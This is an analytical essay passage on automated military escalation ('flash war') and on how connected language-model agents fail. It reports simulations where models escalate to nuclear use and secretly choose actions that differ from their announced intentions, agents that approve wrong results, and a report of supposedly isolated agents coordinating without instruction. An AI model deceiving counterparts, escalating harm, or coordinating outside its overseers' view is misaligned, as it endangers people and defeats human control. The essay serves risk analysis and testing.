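Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. He now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, used the flash crash to explain what could go wrong between armed forces. His argument runs roughly as follows:

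1. Rival forces field systems that respond automatically to the other side's actions.
2. Neither side knows the rules that the other's systems follow.
3. The systems respond to one another faster than people can intervene.
4. No referee has the power to halt both sides.
5. A small incident can therefore grow into fighting that neither side chose.

In a December 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he called this outcome a "flash war". He raised it as a possibility and thought combat might take several decades to reach such a pace.

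The conclusion also requires a loop gain above 1, meaning that each response is stronger than the action that provoked it. Otherwise, two automated systems could each fire once and stop, even if all four premises were true. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest why the gain might be that high. A system designed to maximise its chance of winning may always select escalation as its best immediate move. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Their suggestion is plausible, but they don't show that any fielded weapon behaves this way.

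### Permission to fire

According to Scharre's 2016 report, at least 30 countries have air and missile defences with an automatic mode like Patriot's. Such systems date from the 1980s or earlier, and no war has started because of them. This is the best evidence against the argument, but it is limited. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armed forces have seldom used the automatic modes in combat. The interceptors also target incoming missiles, and destroying a missile does no harm to the force that launched it and gives that force's automation little to respond to, so the loop gain is low by design. A system that automatically fired back at the launcher would be much more dangerous, and the record of missile defence is weak evidence of how it would behave.

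Commanders can also refuse to let machines fire without approval. Scharre reports that senior US officers generally want to keep people in control, but he fears competition will weaken this preference. He cites Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster but decided badly.

Withholding approval to fire can prevent escalation only while commanders can communicate with the weapon. Scharre describes three ways to program an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets it finds. Suppose jamming cuts the links to two rival fail-dangerous drones. If one mistakes the other's evasive turn for an attack run and fires, the other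 fires back, even though both are programmed to attack unapproved targets only in self-defence.

### How fast would the exchange run?

The speed of the loop depends on how soon one side's action triggers the other side's response, and ships don't have to move for that to happen. The comparison with trading programs can therefore still apply, even though they act in milliseconds and a warship needs an hour to cover 50 kilometres.

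Suppose two warships are 100 kilometres apart and their missiles fly at 250 metres a second, so each missile takes 400 seconds to arrive. If each ship's automation responds only when a missile arrives, the crews have almost seven minutes between rounds. If each ship fires as soon as it detects the other's launch, a round might take 20 seconds, and 15 rounds would take five minutes, with the first missile still in flight. With a loop gain of 1.2, salvos would grow to about 15 times their original size over those 15 rounds (1.2¹⁵ ≈ 15.4).

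Ships at that distance can't see each other launch a low-flying missile because the curve of the Earth hides it, so an aircraft or satellite would have to report the launch. Connecting more sensors to the weapons, which is the purpose of a system of systems, therefore shortens the loop.

A five-minute delay is realistic, since the Gettysburg's strike group took almost that long to order a ceasefire after the ship fired at friendly jets. The steepest fall in the flash crash also took several minutes, so the crash did not depend on millisecond speeds alone.

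Automation can also give people more time. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), autonomous systems could reduce the time leaders have for careful thought, but they could also help countries gain time in ways that make nuclear escalation less likely. Scharre makes the same point about AI that detects missile launches sooner and more reliably. The danger of escalation is greater when a force automates its response than when it automates its warnings.

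Brown and his co-authors add that human approval may only delay escalation. If officers approve each step because each one looks reasonable, the loop gain stays above 1 and the exchange still escalates, but more slowly. The delay is still useful because it gives governments time to contact each other.

### Hidden rules and no referee

Scharre calls the exploitation of predictable automation "behavioral hacking". Michael Eisen worked out two booksellers' pricing rules from a week of public prices, but an armed force sees far fewer of its rival's responses, and the rival has good reason to hide its rules.

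Forces could still publish some rules. CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop wargame about uncrewed aircraft and vessels operating near Chinese ones. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for these vehicles even if China refused to do the same or broke its promises. For example, publishing a rule that a drone always turns away at 500 metres would help the other side predict its movements without revealing how it chooses targets.

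Brown and his co-authors propose a treaty requiring all sides to build a circuit breaker into their military AI. If a measure of escalation rose too fast, the breaker would pause or slow offensive action while reconnaissance continued. The measure might combine the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons. They acknowledge that an aggressor could try to stay below the threshold. Enforcement would also be hard, because a side that was winning would have a strong motive to disable its breaker, and its enemy could hardly inspect the software in the middle of a battle.

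An escalation loop continues only if both sides keep responding, so either commander can break it by stopping. A referee is therefore helpful but not strictly necessary. However, the side that stops first leaves the last attack unanswered and may suffer another.

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov thought that an attack with only five made no sense, and ground radars had detected nothing, so he took the risk of reporting a malfunction. The false alarm came from sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre remarks that an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. The incident is strong evidence for keeping a person in the decision, but weaker evidence that rival automated systems could start a flash war, because the error passed from a satellite to an officer and no American system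 was responding to anything.

An American aircraft's attack on a Patriot battery in 2003 is a closer parallel, although both were on the same side. The pilot fired because the battery's radar had locked on to the aircraft, so one system's routine action provoked an attack by the other. The exchange went no further because the radar lock had ended.

### Where the analogy is strongest

| Setting | What fits the argument | What doesn't |
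|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Programs act in fractions of a second and can copy themselves across borders | The best-known cases spread without an automated response from a rival |
| Drone swarms | Distances are short and there are too many drones for people to supervise | Most drones in Ukraine are still remotely controlled, according to Scharre |
| Missile defence | People are often too slow, and automatic modes already exist | Interceptors destroy missiles and leave the launcher alone |

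Cyber operations already come closest to the required speed. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre compares two programs that spread beyond their targets. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards prevented collateral damage. NotPetya, a Russian program aimed at Ukraine in 2017, had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage. Both show how quickly software can escape its makers' control, but neither involved two automated opponents, as an automated attack on an automated defence would. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. Blocking an attack is much less likely to provoke a response than striking back at its apparent source, which may be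 an innocent third party's computer.

Of the three cases, drone swarms fit the argument best in the longer run. Scharre expects swarms to overwhelm human defenders, leading them to automate more of the defence. Two swarms a few hundred metres apart could then respond to each other every second or two. Missile defence fits the argument least, unless a force connects its warning system to an automatic counter-attack.

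### The half that neither side can test

Hostile forces can't connect their systems in an exercise, as coalition partners can, so the systems first interact when the forces meet. Each side tests its systems against a stand-in for the enemy, and the results hold only as far as the stand-in resembles the enemy's actual systems. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that even systems that do well in testing may interact with the enemy's in unknown ways.

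The small-gain theorem guarantees that a feedback loop is stable if the product of the two sides' gains is below 1, although real weapons rarely have a single, constant gain. Suppose Blue measures its own gain as 0.8. The loop is certain to be stable if Red's gain is below 1.25, but Blue can only guess at Red's gain. If it is really 1.4, the product is 1.12 and the theorem does not guarantee stability. Red can likewise only guess at Blue's gain.

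Leys (2018) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* why experience may not make autonomous weapons predictable. A more adaptable enemy could easily defeat a perfectly predictable weapon, so designers have a reason to keep some unpredictability. Each side also wants to deploy its newest systems, so lessons from a clash between older ones may not apply. A force therefore can't be sure when even its own weapons might fire first. Recording the weapons' decisions, as the Defense Science Board has suggested, helps to explain an accident only after it has happened.

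If Blue's systems never automatically attack anything except incoming missiles, their gain along the path of retaliation is close to zero, and so is the product of the two sides' gains, however strongly Red responds. Blue can test this restraint by itself, without knowing anything about Red, but it can't conclude that Red will stop attacking or that Blue's own officers won't escalate.

### Wargames with human players

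*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, drew on a wargame. In the scenario, as Wong describes it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could lead to equally fast escalation.

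The researchers found that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. They had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring, but the fighting spread until people died, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This weakens the reply that commanders can simply withhold permission, because in a crisis they may grant it to look determined.

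RAND calls the study exploratory. A wargame like this contains no working weapon software, so the machines follow the rules and the players' settings. The game shows that experienced people can fail to foresee the consequences of such rules, but it does not estimate how often this would happen.

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, got a different result from crisis games in early 2023. The games were a randomised trial that varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies. The findings are compatible, because CSIS tested how people respond to the idea of a rival's AI, whereas autonomous systems took part in RAND's simulated fighting.

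### Language models as leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, was the first widely cited crisis simulation with language models. They tested five off-the-shelf models and scored their actions. In a brief for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they report that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. The only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's answers, escalated the most. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

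In the most detailed of the newer experiments, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

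Models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a hidden score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. With a small probability, the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side whose action it had changed. Such accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games.

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. The counts below convert Payne's percentages.

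| Model | Made nuclear threats or shows of force | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, after choosing severe nuclear actions scored 725 and 950, which the accident rule raised to 1,000. These were the experiment's closest cases to a flash war set off by a fault, but in both the model was already close to the top of the scale.

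The opponents' responses are the closest thing to a measure of loop gain. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons more often, and won more often, when a scenario had a deadline. Without a deadline, it used them in one of the six sides it played and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight sides it played and won six of eight games against other models. In two deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint, predicted more restraint, and lost to a nuclear strike. Payne concludes that testers should vary time pressure as well as scenarios and opponents.

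These results also illustrate the problem with testing a model against a stand-in for a rival's model. GPT-5.2's game against itself ran for the full 40 turns, while Claude's game against itself ended after seven. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only against a copy of itself, with no deadline, would have had little warning of how it behaved against a different model as a deadline approached.

An earlier study had similar results. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from language models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models cooperated readily, which proved disastrous against hostile opponents.

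*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests a narrower question: whether the language of the prompt affects a model's decision. In a game between two invented nations, only one of which has nuclear weapons, the experimenters script nine rounds of rising tension and let the model decide only the tenth. The paper's full title suggests trying Japanese. Changing only the language isolates its effect, but the design can't show a feedback loop because no opponent responds to the model's choice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to proliferation and arms control.

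### What a simulated crisis can show

Simulations like Payne's can show that an outcome is possible and that it is associated with a particular condition, such as a deadline, but they can't give the probability of a real war. Payne's study had only twenty-one games, and each pair of models met only a few times under each condition. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

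The prompts may have encouraged some of the aggression. One scenario told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and the models' briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini was partly playing an assigned role when it called its unpredictability a tool. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for calibrated AI players and for games repeated under controlled conditions. Payne likewise thinks simulations are useful only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning.

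The models also had a different job from the AI in fielded systems, which mostly classifies tracks, ranks threats or suggests options. None of the systems described earlier decides whether a country goes to war. A classifier does not take national prestige into account, and its mistakes could start an exchange for different reasons.

Payne's games also did not model speed. Both sides moved once per turn, however long the models took to answer, and they still escalated. His results are therefore evidence about whether responses grow, but not about whether machines would act too fast for the people supervising them. RAND's game did address speed, but people made the choices for its imaginary machines. Nobody has yet published an experiment that runs two rivals' actual response software against each other in real time, and the rivals have strong reasons to prevent one.

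## What happens when AI models are connected to one another

The language models in Payne's crisis games played against each other. Models within one force's network are more likely to work together, with one model's output becoming another's instructions. Almost all the evidence about such teams comes from non-military systems, mostly from studies of models that write software, solve mathematics problems or search the web together.

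Richard and colleagues give four reasons why testing components separately can miss how a team of agents behaves. The team may do something that nobody can trace to a single agent. Outputs that are each valid may contradict one another when combined. Agents may treat an error as more credible as they pass it on. How the agents are connected may matter as much as the choice of model.

### Sentences as interfaces

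Engineers normally specify an interface before they connect anything to it. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a satellite whose bought-in control software was not designed for the range of values that the sensor produces. The software may crash when the two are connected. As with the radar and the gun that measured height differently, a tester can find the mismatch by comparing the two specifications.

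The interface between two language-model agents is the text that one writes at run time and the other interprets. Suppose a model that monitors radar tells a planning model, "Hold the interceptors until track 12 is confirmed." The radar model uses "confirmed" to mean confirmed as hostile, but the planning model interprets it as confirmed to be a real object and not a false echo, so it releases the interceptors as soon as a second radar picks up the track. Checks for late messages and out-of-range values would not detect this error.

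Words for confidence cause the same problem. One model may use "probably hostile" for any probability above 60 per cent, while the planning model that receives the phrase treats it as 85 per cent and acts on anything above 80. If the force replaces the planning model with a newer one, the new model may interpret "probably" differently, which changes the interface even though the sending model is the same.

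A force can make its agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing sentences, so that testers again have a format to check. However, the agents can then no longer explain circumstances the form's designers did not foresee, and that ability is much of the reason for using language models. A correctly filled field can also contain a bad judgement, as with the score of 0.91 that two design teams understood differently.

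*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), by Alistair Reid and others, distinguishes two effects of connecting agents: known failures become more or less common, and new ones appear. A planner that misreads one in 50 instructions from its testers might misread one in five from another model that phrases them oddly. Two planners can also deadlock, which neither could do alone.

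### Failures that nobody can pin on one agent

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven open-source systems in which several language-model agents share a task. In one of them, ChatDev, the agents play the roles in a software company. The researchers collected more than 200 transcripts, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve its task. Six of the systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, failed in 41 to 86.7 per cent of runs. The systems had different tasks, so these rates do not show which system is best.

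From the transcripts, the researchers derived 14 ways of failing, in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 41.8% | Disobeying the task instructions; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against its own reasoning |
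| Checking the result | 21.3% | Stopping too early; checking little or nothing; checking wrongly |

Many of these failures are not emergent in the tester's sense, because an agent that repeats steps or disobeys its instructions may well do so alone, where a component test could catch it. The middle group is the most relevant to connected agents, though even there an agent can act against its own reasoning without being influenced by others. The researchers labelled what went wrong but did not disconnect agents to see whether the failures stopped, so the shares describe symptoms better than causes.

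The annotators needed practice to apply the labels consistently. When three of them first labelled the same five transcripts, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they rewrote the definitions together, it reached 0.88.

People agree more easily on what kind of failure occurred than on which agent caused it. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators who knew multi-agent systems well read complete transcripts of failed runs, and each named the agent mainly responsible and the step at which the failure began. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement as measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised drawing only tentative conclusions from values below 0.8 and none from values below 0.667.

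The inquiries into friendly fire lacked records, such as the state of the Tornado's transponder. These annotators had every message and still disagreed, because deciding which step was the mistake takes judgement. If a sender writes an ambiguous sentence and a planner picks the wrong reading, a reasonable person could blame either one, and fixing either one might prevent the failure. The annotators later settled on common labels, but their task assumed that one agent was mainly to blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) drops that assumption and records each expert's own view of which action was wrong and what the agent should have done.

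Using AI to diagnose failures doesn't remove disagreement about their causes. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that AI judges given the same final response and the same correct answer can disagree about why a run failed. It also reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, so a crew relying on a team of AI models might not learn that there was a failure to investigate.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 transcripts from Cemri's data for one type of error that arises when several agents use shared data at the same time. It found none, which puts the true rate below about 0.6 per cent of runs with 95 per cent confidence. The downloaded dataset held 1,242 transcripts, fewer than the 1,642 originally reported. The agents in those transcripts mostly conversed and called tools. Agents that all update one air picture would have many more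 chances to overwrite one another's work, so the result is reassuring only for systems like those studied.

Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone will not fix these failures. They cite Perrow's work on accidents and argue that a badly structured organisation can fail even if its members are capable. Clearer roles and a changed structure improved ChatDev's results by 15.6 per cent, which left it far from reliable. GPT-4o and Claude 3 are now old models, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. The argument about structure could still hold, but rates measured on one generation of models are not enough to confirm or refute it.

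### Valid outputs that contradict one another

Richard and colleagues illustrate this pathway with a hypothetical planning system, in which an orchestrating agent delegates supply, strike and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each subagent returns a plan that is sound on its own, but the three plans may assume different positions and times for the same forces.

Suppose the supply plan delivers fuel to the west bank of a river at 06:00, on the assumption that a brigade will cross at 08:00. The strike plan has the brigade across by 05:00 to keep it clear of the bombing. Testers who check each plan separately will find enough fuel in the right place and friendly forces at a safe distance, but the fuel will arrive an hour after the brigade has left. In a human headquarters, the supply officer and the strike officer would probably have discovered this when they talked. When an orchestrating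 agent coordinates the plans instead, the officers no longer have that conversation, so the check it provided is lost.

Comparing the two timetables would catch this contradiction. Listing every assumption that two plans might share is harder, because an agent does not necessarily write its assumptions down.

Puzzle experiments provide evidence that agents fail to compare assumptions. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) classified the failures of teams whose members all ran on the same model. These included 109 cases of moving without confirming the layout, 78 of stating incomplete information, 64 of stating wrong counts without confirming them, and 33 of not clarifying conflicting constraints in a scheduling task. The counts are rough, because four experts who judged how well the agents had grounded their statements reached a kappa of only about 0.4. The pattern is still plausible, because an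 agent that never asks can't find out that its partner is working from different assumptions.

Asking agents to agree can hide a contradiction instead of resolving it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents instructed to align with one another settled near the midpoint of their estimates. The closest match among Cemri's modes was agents interpreting the same target differently. If one agent puts the chance of an attack at 90 per cent and another at 10 per cent because they understand "attack" differently, the midpoint of 50 per cent is not an estimate of either event.

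Outputs can also be harmless separately but harmful together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) studied attackers with access to more than one model. One pair of models produced unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, although neither model did so more than 3 per cent of the time alone. Other pairs showed smaller gaps. The effect appeared for several kinds of misuse, and it did not require the safer model to produce anything malicious.

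In this adversarial setting, somebody chose the models and tasks in order to cause harm, so the 43 per cent does not estimate how often a military team of agents would go wrong by accident. It does show that a system made of safe models can be unsafe. Yi Xie and colleagues (2026) have since raised the same concern about "skills", packages of instructions that users add to an agent, which may be harmful in combination even if each is benign. The adversarial case matters as much as the accidental one for armed forces because they expect deliberate attack.

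### Errors that gain authority

Suppose a model reading sensor data writes, "One weak return, possibly a missile launcher." A summarising model shortens this to "Possible missile launcher." A planning model then lists the site under "Launchers", and the officer who sees the list has no reason to think it rests on one weak return. Each model shortened the text as its designers intended, without inventing anything.

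*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from an experiment in which agents estimated probabilities. In a sequential pipeline, where each agent works on the previous agent's output, the later agents did not check whether the earlier evidence had any substance, and the pipeline produced a confident probability. This single case study shows that this can happen, but not how often.

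Repeating a report, like rewording it, can make the recipient too confident in what it says. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a ship is hostile, or odds of 1 to 4. A sensor report arrives that is four times as likely if the ship is hostile as if it isn't, so the odds become 4 to 4, or 50 per cent. If three agents each relay that report in their own words, and the officer or a fourth agent takes them for three independent reports, the odds are multiplied by 4 three times, giving 64 to 4, or 94 per cent. Unless each message names its original source, the recipient can't tell that two of them add no new evidence.

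Whether errors build up depends on how often agents correct them. Let x be the share of reports that are wrong at one point in a chain. If the next agent spoils 2 per cent of correct reports and repairs a fraction c of wrong ones, the share after it is

x′ = (1 − c)x + 0.02(1 − x)

In a long chain, the share of wrong reports settles at 0.02/(0.02 + c), where 0.02 is each agent's error rate on correct inputs and c is the share of incoming errors it corrects. If each agent corrects half of the errors it receives, about 3.8 per cent of reports end up wrong. If each corrects a tenth, 16.7 per cent end up wrong, although a test of any agent on correct inputs would still show an error rate of 2 per cent. Agents are also less likely to check an error that is stated with more certainty at each step, so c may fall along the chain and the final share of wrong reports may be higher.

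The evidence on checking is discouraging. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri's 14 modes to agents running on newer models. Wrong verification, in which an agent approves an erroneous result, occurred in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent. Faulty checks and failure go together, but the comparison can't show whether one causes the other, since a hard task makes both more likely. In half of its successful runs, GPT-OSS-120B got the right result despite a faulty check, so a tester who looked only at results would have counted those runs as passes.

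Agents can also ignore correct information from other agents. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that could consult a stronger model. On SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, there were many failures between agents in runs where something outside the agent decided when it should consult. The most common was ignoring the advice. Such failures were less prominent on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers labelled only failed runs, and part of the increase over agents that never consult is true by definition, because those agents have no advice to ignore.

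### Wiring

According to Richard and colleagues, whether an error grows or fades depends more on the topology, meaning which agents pass messages to which, than on the error itself. They cite several studies in support, including a 2026 test by Lorenz Wiesmeier and colleagues of how well agent teams working on engineering problems withstand attacks.

The way agents are connected could greatly affect how far errors spread. Suppose six agents form a chain and none of them corrects errors. An error by the first agent reaches the five others and an error by the last reaches none, so an error reaches 2.5 other agents on average. Now suppose five agents are connected to a sixth at the centre, which forwards everything it receives. An error by any agent then reaches all five others. If the central agent instead catches every error sent to it, an outer agent's error reaches only the centre, while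 the central agent's own errors still reach all five others. The average falls to (5 + 5 × 1)/6, or about 1.7. The star is therefore either much worse or somewhat better than the chain, depending on the central agent's ability to catch errors.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* found that each arrangement of agents had a characteristic failure. The pipeline produced false confidence, and the consensus arrangement produced midpoint answers. In a third arrangement, agents criticised one another's answers, which made an agent with a correct minority view abandon it. Aboard the ships around the Gettysburg, one legal officer noticed a friendly marking that others had missed. Agents that put pressure on dissenters would tend to lose such a warning, even if each could recognise the marking in a test.

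According to the paper, a designer could predict from the specification of an arrangement of connected models which failures it is likely to have. Testers would then know what to look for before running anything. So far, only a few case studies support this claim.

Two larger studies from 2026, one by Cornelius Emde and colleagues and the other by Abdelghny Orogat and Ana Rostam, compare whole frameworks, the software that determines how agents exchange messages and divide the work. Richard and colleagues report that both studies found the choice of framework affected performance about as much as the choice of model. The comparison used a common test harness that held other variables constant, so the difference did not come from the tasks. A laboratory that certifies a model but leaves the framework to the integrator has therefore not tested a factor that affects performance about as much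 as the model does.

A system's wiring diagram may not show every connection between its AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another during a test in July without being instructed to.

### Gains that disappear in the noise

Although the way models are connected has large effects, even well-connected teams mostly don't beat single agents by a wide margin. Cemri and colleagues note that the gains on popular benchmarks are often minimal. According to Richard and colleagues, Alibek Kaliyev and Artem Maryanskyy examined ten recent coordination architectures in 2026, and for seven of them the reported effects were smaller than the threshold for run-to-run noise, the variation between repeated attempts by the same system at the same tasks.

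This noise can be large. Suppose a single agent and a team each attempt 100 tasks, and both have a 60 per cent chance of success on every task. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points, and that of the difference between the two scores is 6.9 points. Luck alone will separate the scores by more than 13.6 points in about one comparison in 20, so a reported gain of five points could easily be due to chance. Each system would have to attempt about 740 tasks to bring the 13.6-point margin down to five. Running both systems on the same tasks and comparing them task by task reduces this number, because neither can then benefit from drawing easier tasks.

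This finding weakens the case for both alarm and enthusiasm about connecting models. If connecting them mostly makes no measurable difference, connected models may be less troublesome than the catalogue of failures suggests, and a single agent might also have had many of the failures that Cemri's annotators found. The framework studies do not necessarily conflict with this, since a poor framework can fail at many tasks while a good one barely improves on a single agent.

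But the noise also hides harmful interactions. An experiment too small to confirm a five-point gain is far too small to detect an interaction that occurs once in 10,000 runs, a rate that would be disastrous in air defence. Average benchmark scores also don't distinguish between kinds of failure, so a team of agents could solve as many tasks as a single agent and still fail in a new way on the rest.

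### Correlated error and the monoculture argument

Armed forces often justify connecting a second model by saying it will catch the first one's mistakes. It helps less if the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose two classifiers each label aircraft as hostile or friendly, and each is wrong with probability p. Write 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Each classifier's result then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). If ρ is the correlation between the two results, their covariance is ρp(1 − p), and the chance that both are 1 is the product of the means plus the covariance:

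P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two classifiers each have an error rate of p = 0.05 and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both are wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases, or 25 in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, both are wrong in 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.031 of cases, or 310 in 10,000. That is about 12 times as many, but testing each classifier separately would give the same results in both situations. With ρ = 0.6, when the first classifier is wrong, there is a 62 per cent chance that the second is wrong too. Because there are only two labels, both then give the same wrong label, and the operator sees two systems in agreement.

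Making the classifiers' errors less correlated can help more than making each classifier more accurate. Halving both error rates to 2.5 per cent while ρ stays at 0.6 leaves both wrong in about 1.5 per cent of cases. Keeping the original error rates of 5 per cent and reducing ρ to 0.2 leaves both wrong in 1.2 per cent. If the second classifier is wrong twice as often as the first but their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, of cases.

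Adding more models of the same kind also soon stops helping. If n models have the same error rate and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, their average answer varies about as much as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. Ten models with ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

Measurements suggest that real models share mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. The 60 per cent figure is not a value of ρ, which depends on how often two models fail on the same question. It also does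 not describe military classifiers, which work on radar tracks and images. But it makes independence a poor default assumption for models trained on much the same data.

Critics call reliance on a few shared models a monoculture, after the farming practice in which one disease can destroy a whole crop. Richard and colleagues warn that a fleet of agents built on one or two base models can fail together for the same reason, which no test of a single system would reveal. They cite work by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022), who found that separate decisions became more alike when the systems behind them shared an underlying model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* lists monoculture collapse among its main failure modes. In war, a decoy that deceives one model would probably deceive every model built on the same base. Agents that share memory can also change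 their behaviour together while in service.

Kim's results suggest that buying models from different suppliers may help less than procurement officers hope, because models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. To find out how far this is true of two particular models, someone would have to measure ρ by running both on the same difficult cases and recording where each one fails.

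Diversity also gives the crew more work, because someone has to settle each disagreement between the classifiers. The pair with 5 per cent error rates and ρ = 0.6 disagree in 3.8 per cent of cases. If the second classifier is the independent one that errs 10 per cent of the time, they disagree in 14 per cent. Settling these disagreements is useful work on a quiet day, but in a raid, a crew that had to settle one track in seven might start following whichever classifier it trusted more, and the other would then no longer be a check.

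## When component tests support claims about the whole

Pairs of classifiers with identical test reports can differ twelvefold in how often both fail together, so component tests alone can't settle every question about an assembly. Armed forces still depend on these tests because no battery can fire thousands of interceptors to measure its classifier's error rate, and the next software update would make the results out of date anyway. Buyers therefore combine test results for the parts into a claim about the whole, and engineers can check whether that inference is sound.

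### The inference and its premises

Written out in full, the inference has four premises:

1. Each component meets its specification on the inputs that testers gave it.
2. In service, each component's inputs stay within the range that the tests covered.
3. Engineers know every interface between the components, and the interfaces don't change.
4. The property claimed for the whole follows from the specifications of the parts and their connections.

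If all four conditions hold, the whole has the property. If any one fails, the whole may still have it, but the component tests are no longer evidence that it does.

The first premise holds better for a radar than for an AI model. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, so an aircraft at 80 kilometres returns a sixteenth of the power it returned at 40. Testers who measure the error at both distances can use this relationship to estimate the error at 60. A conventional program can treat two nearly identical inputs differently if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold, but engineers can read the code, find the thresholds and test both sides of each.

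A trained model offers neither kind of help. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) warn that testers can't make inferences about untested scenarios when a system is a black box. Writing the specification is also difficult. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) notes that researchers had no agreed formal definition of correctness for machine-learning algorithms. An engineer who could write an exact rule for separating hostile from friendly aircraft wouldn't need to train a classifier, so the specification is usually an error rate on some population of tracks.

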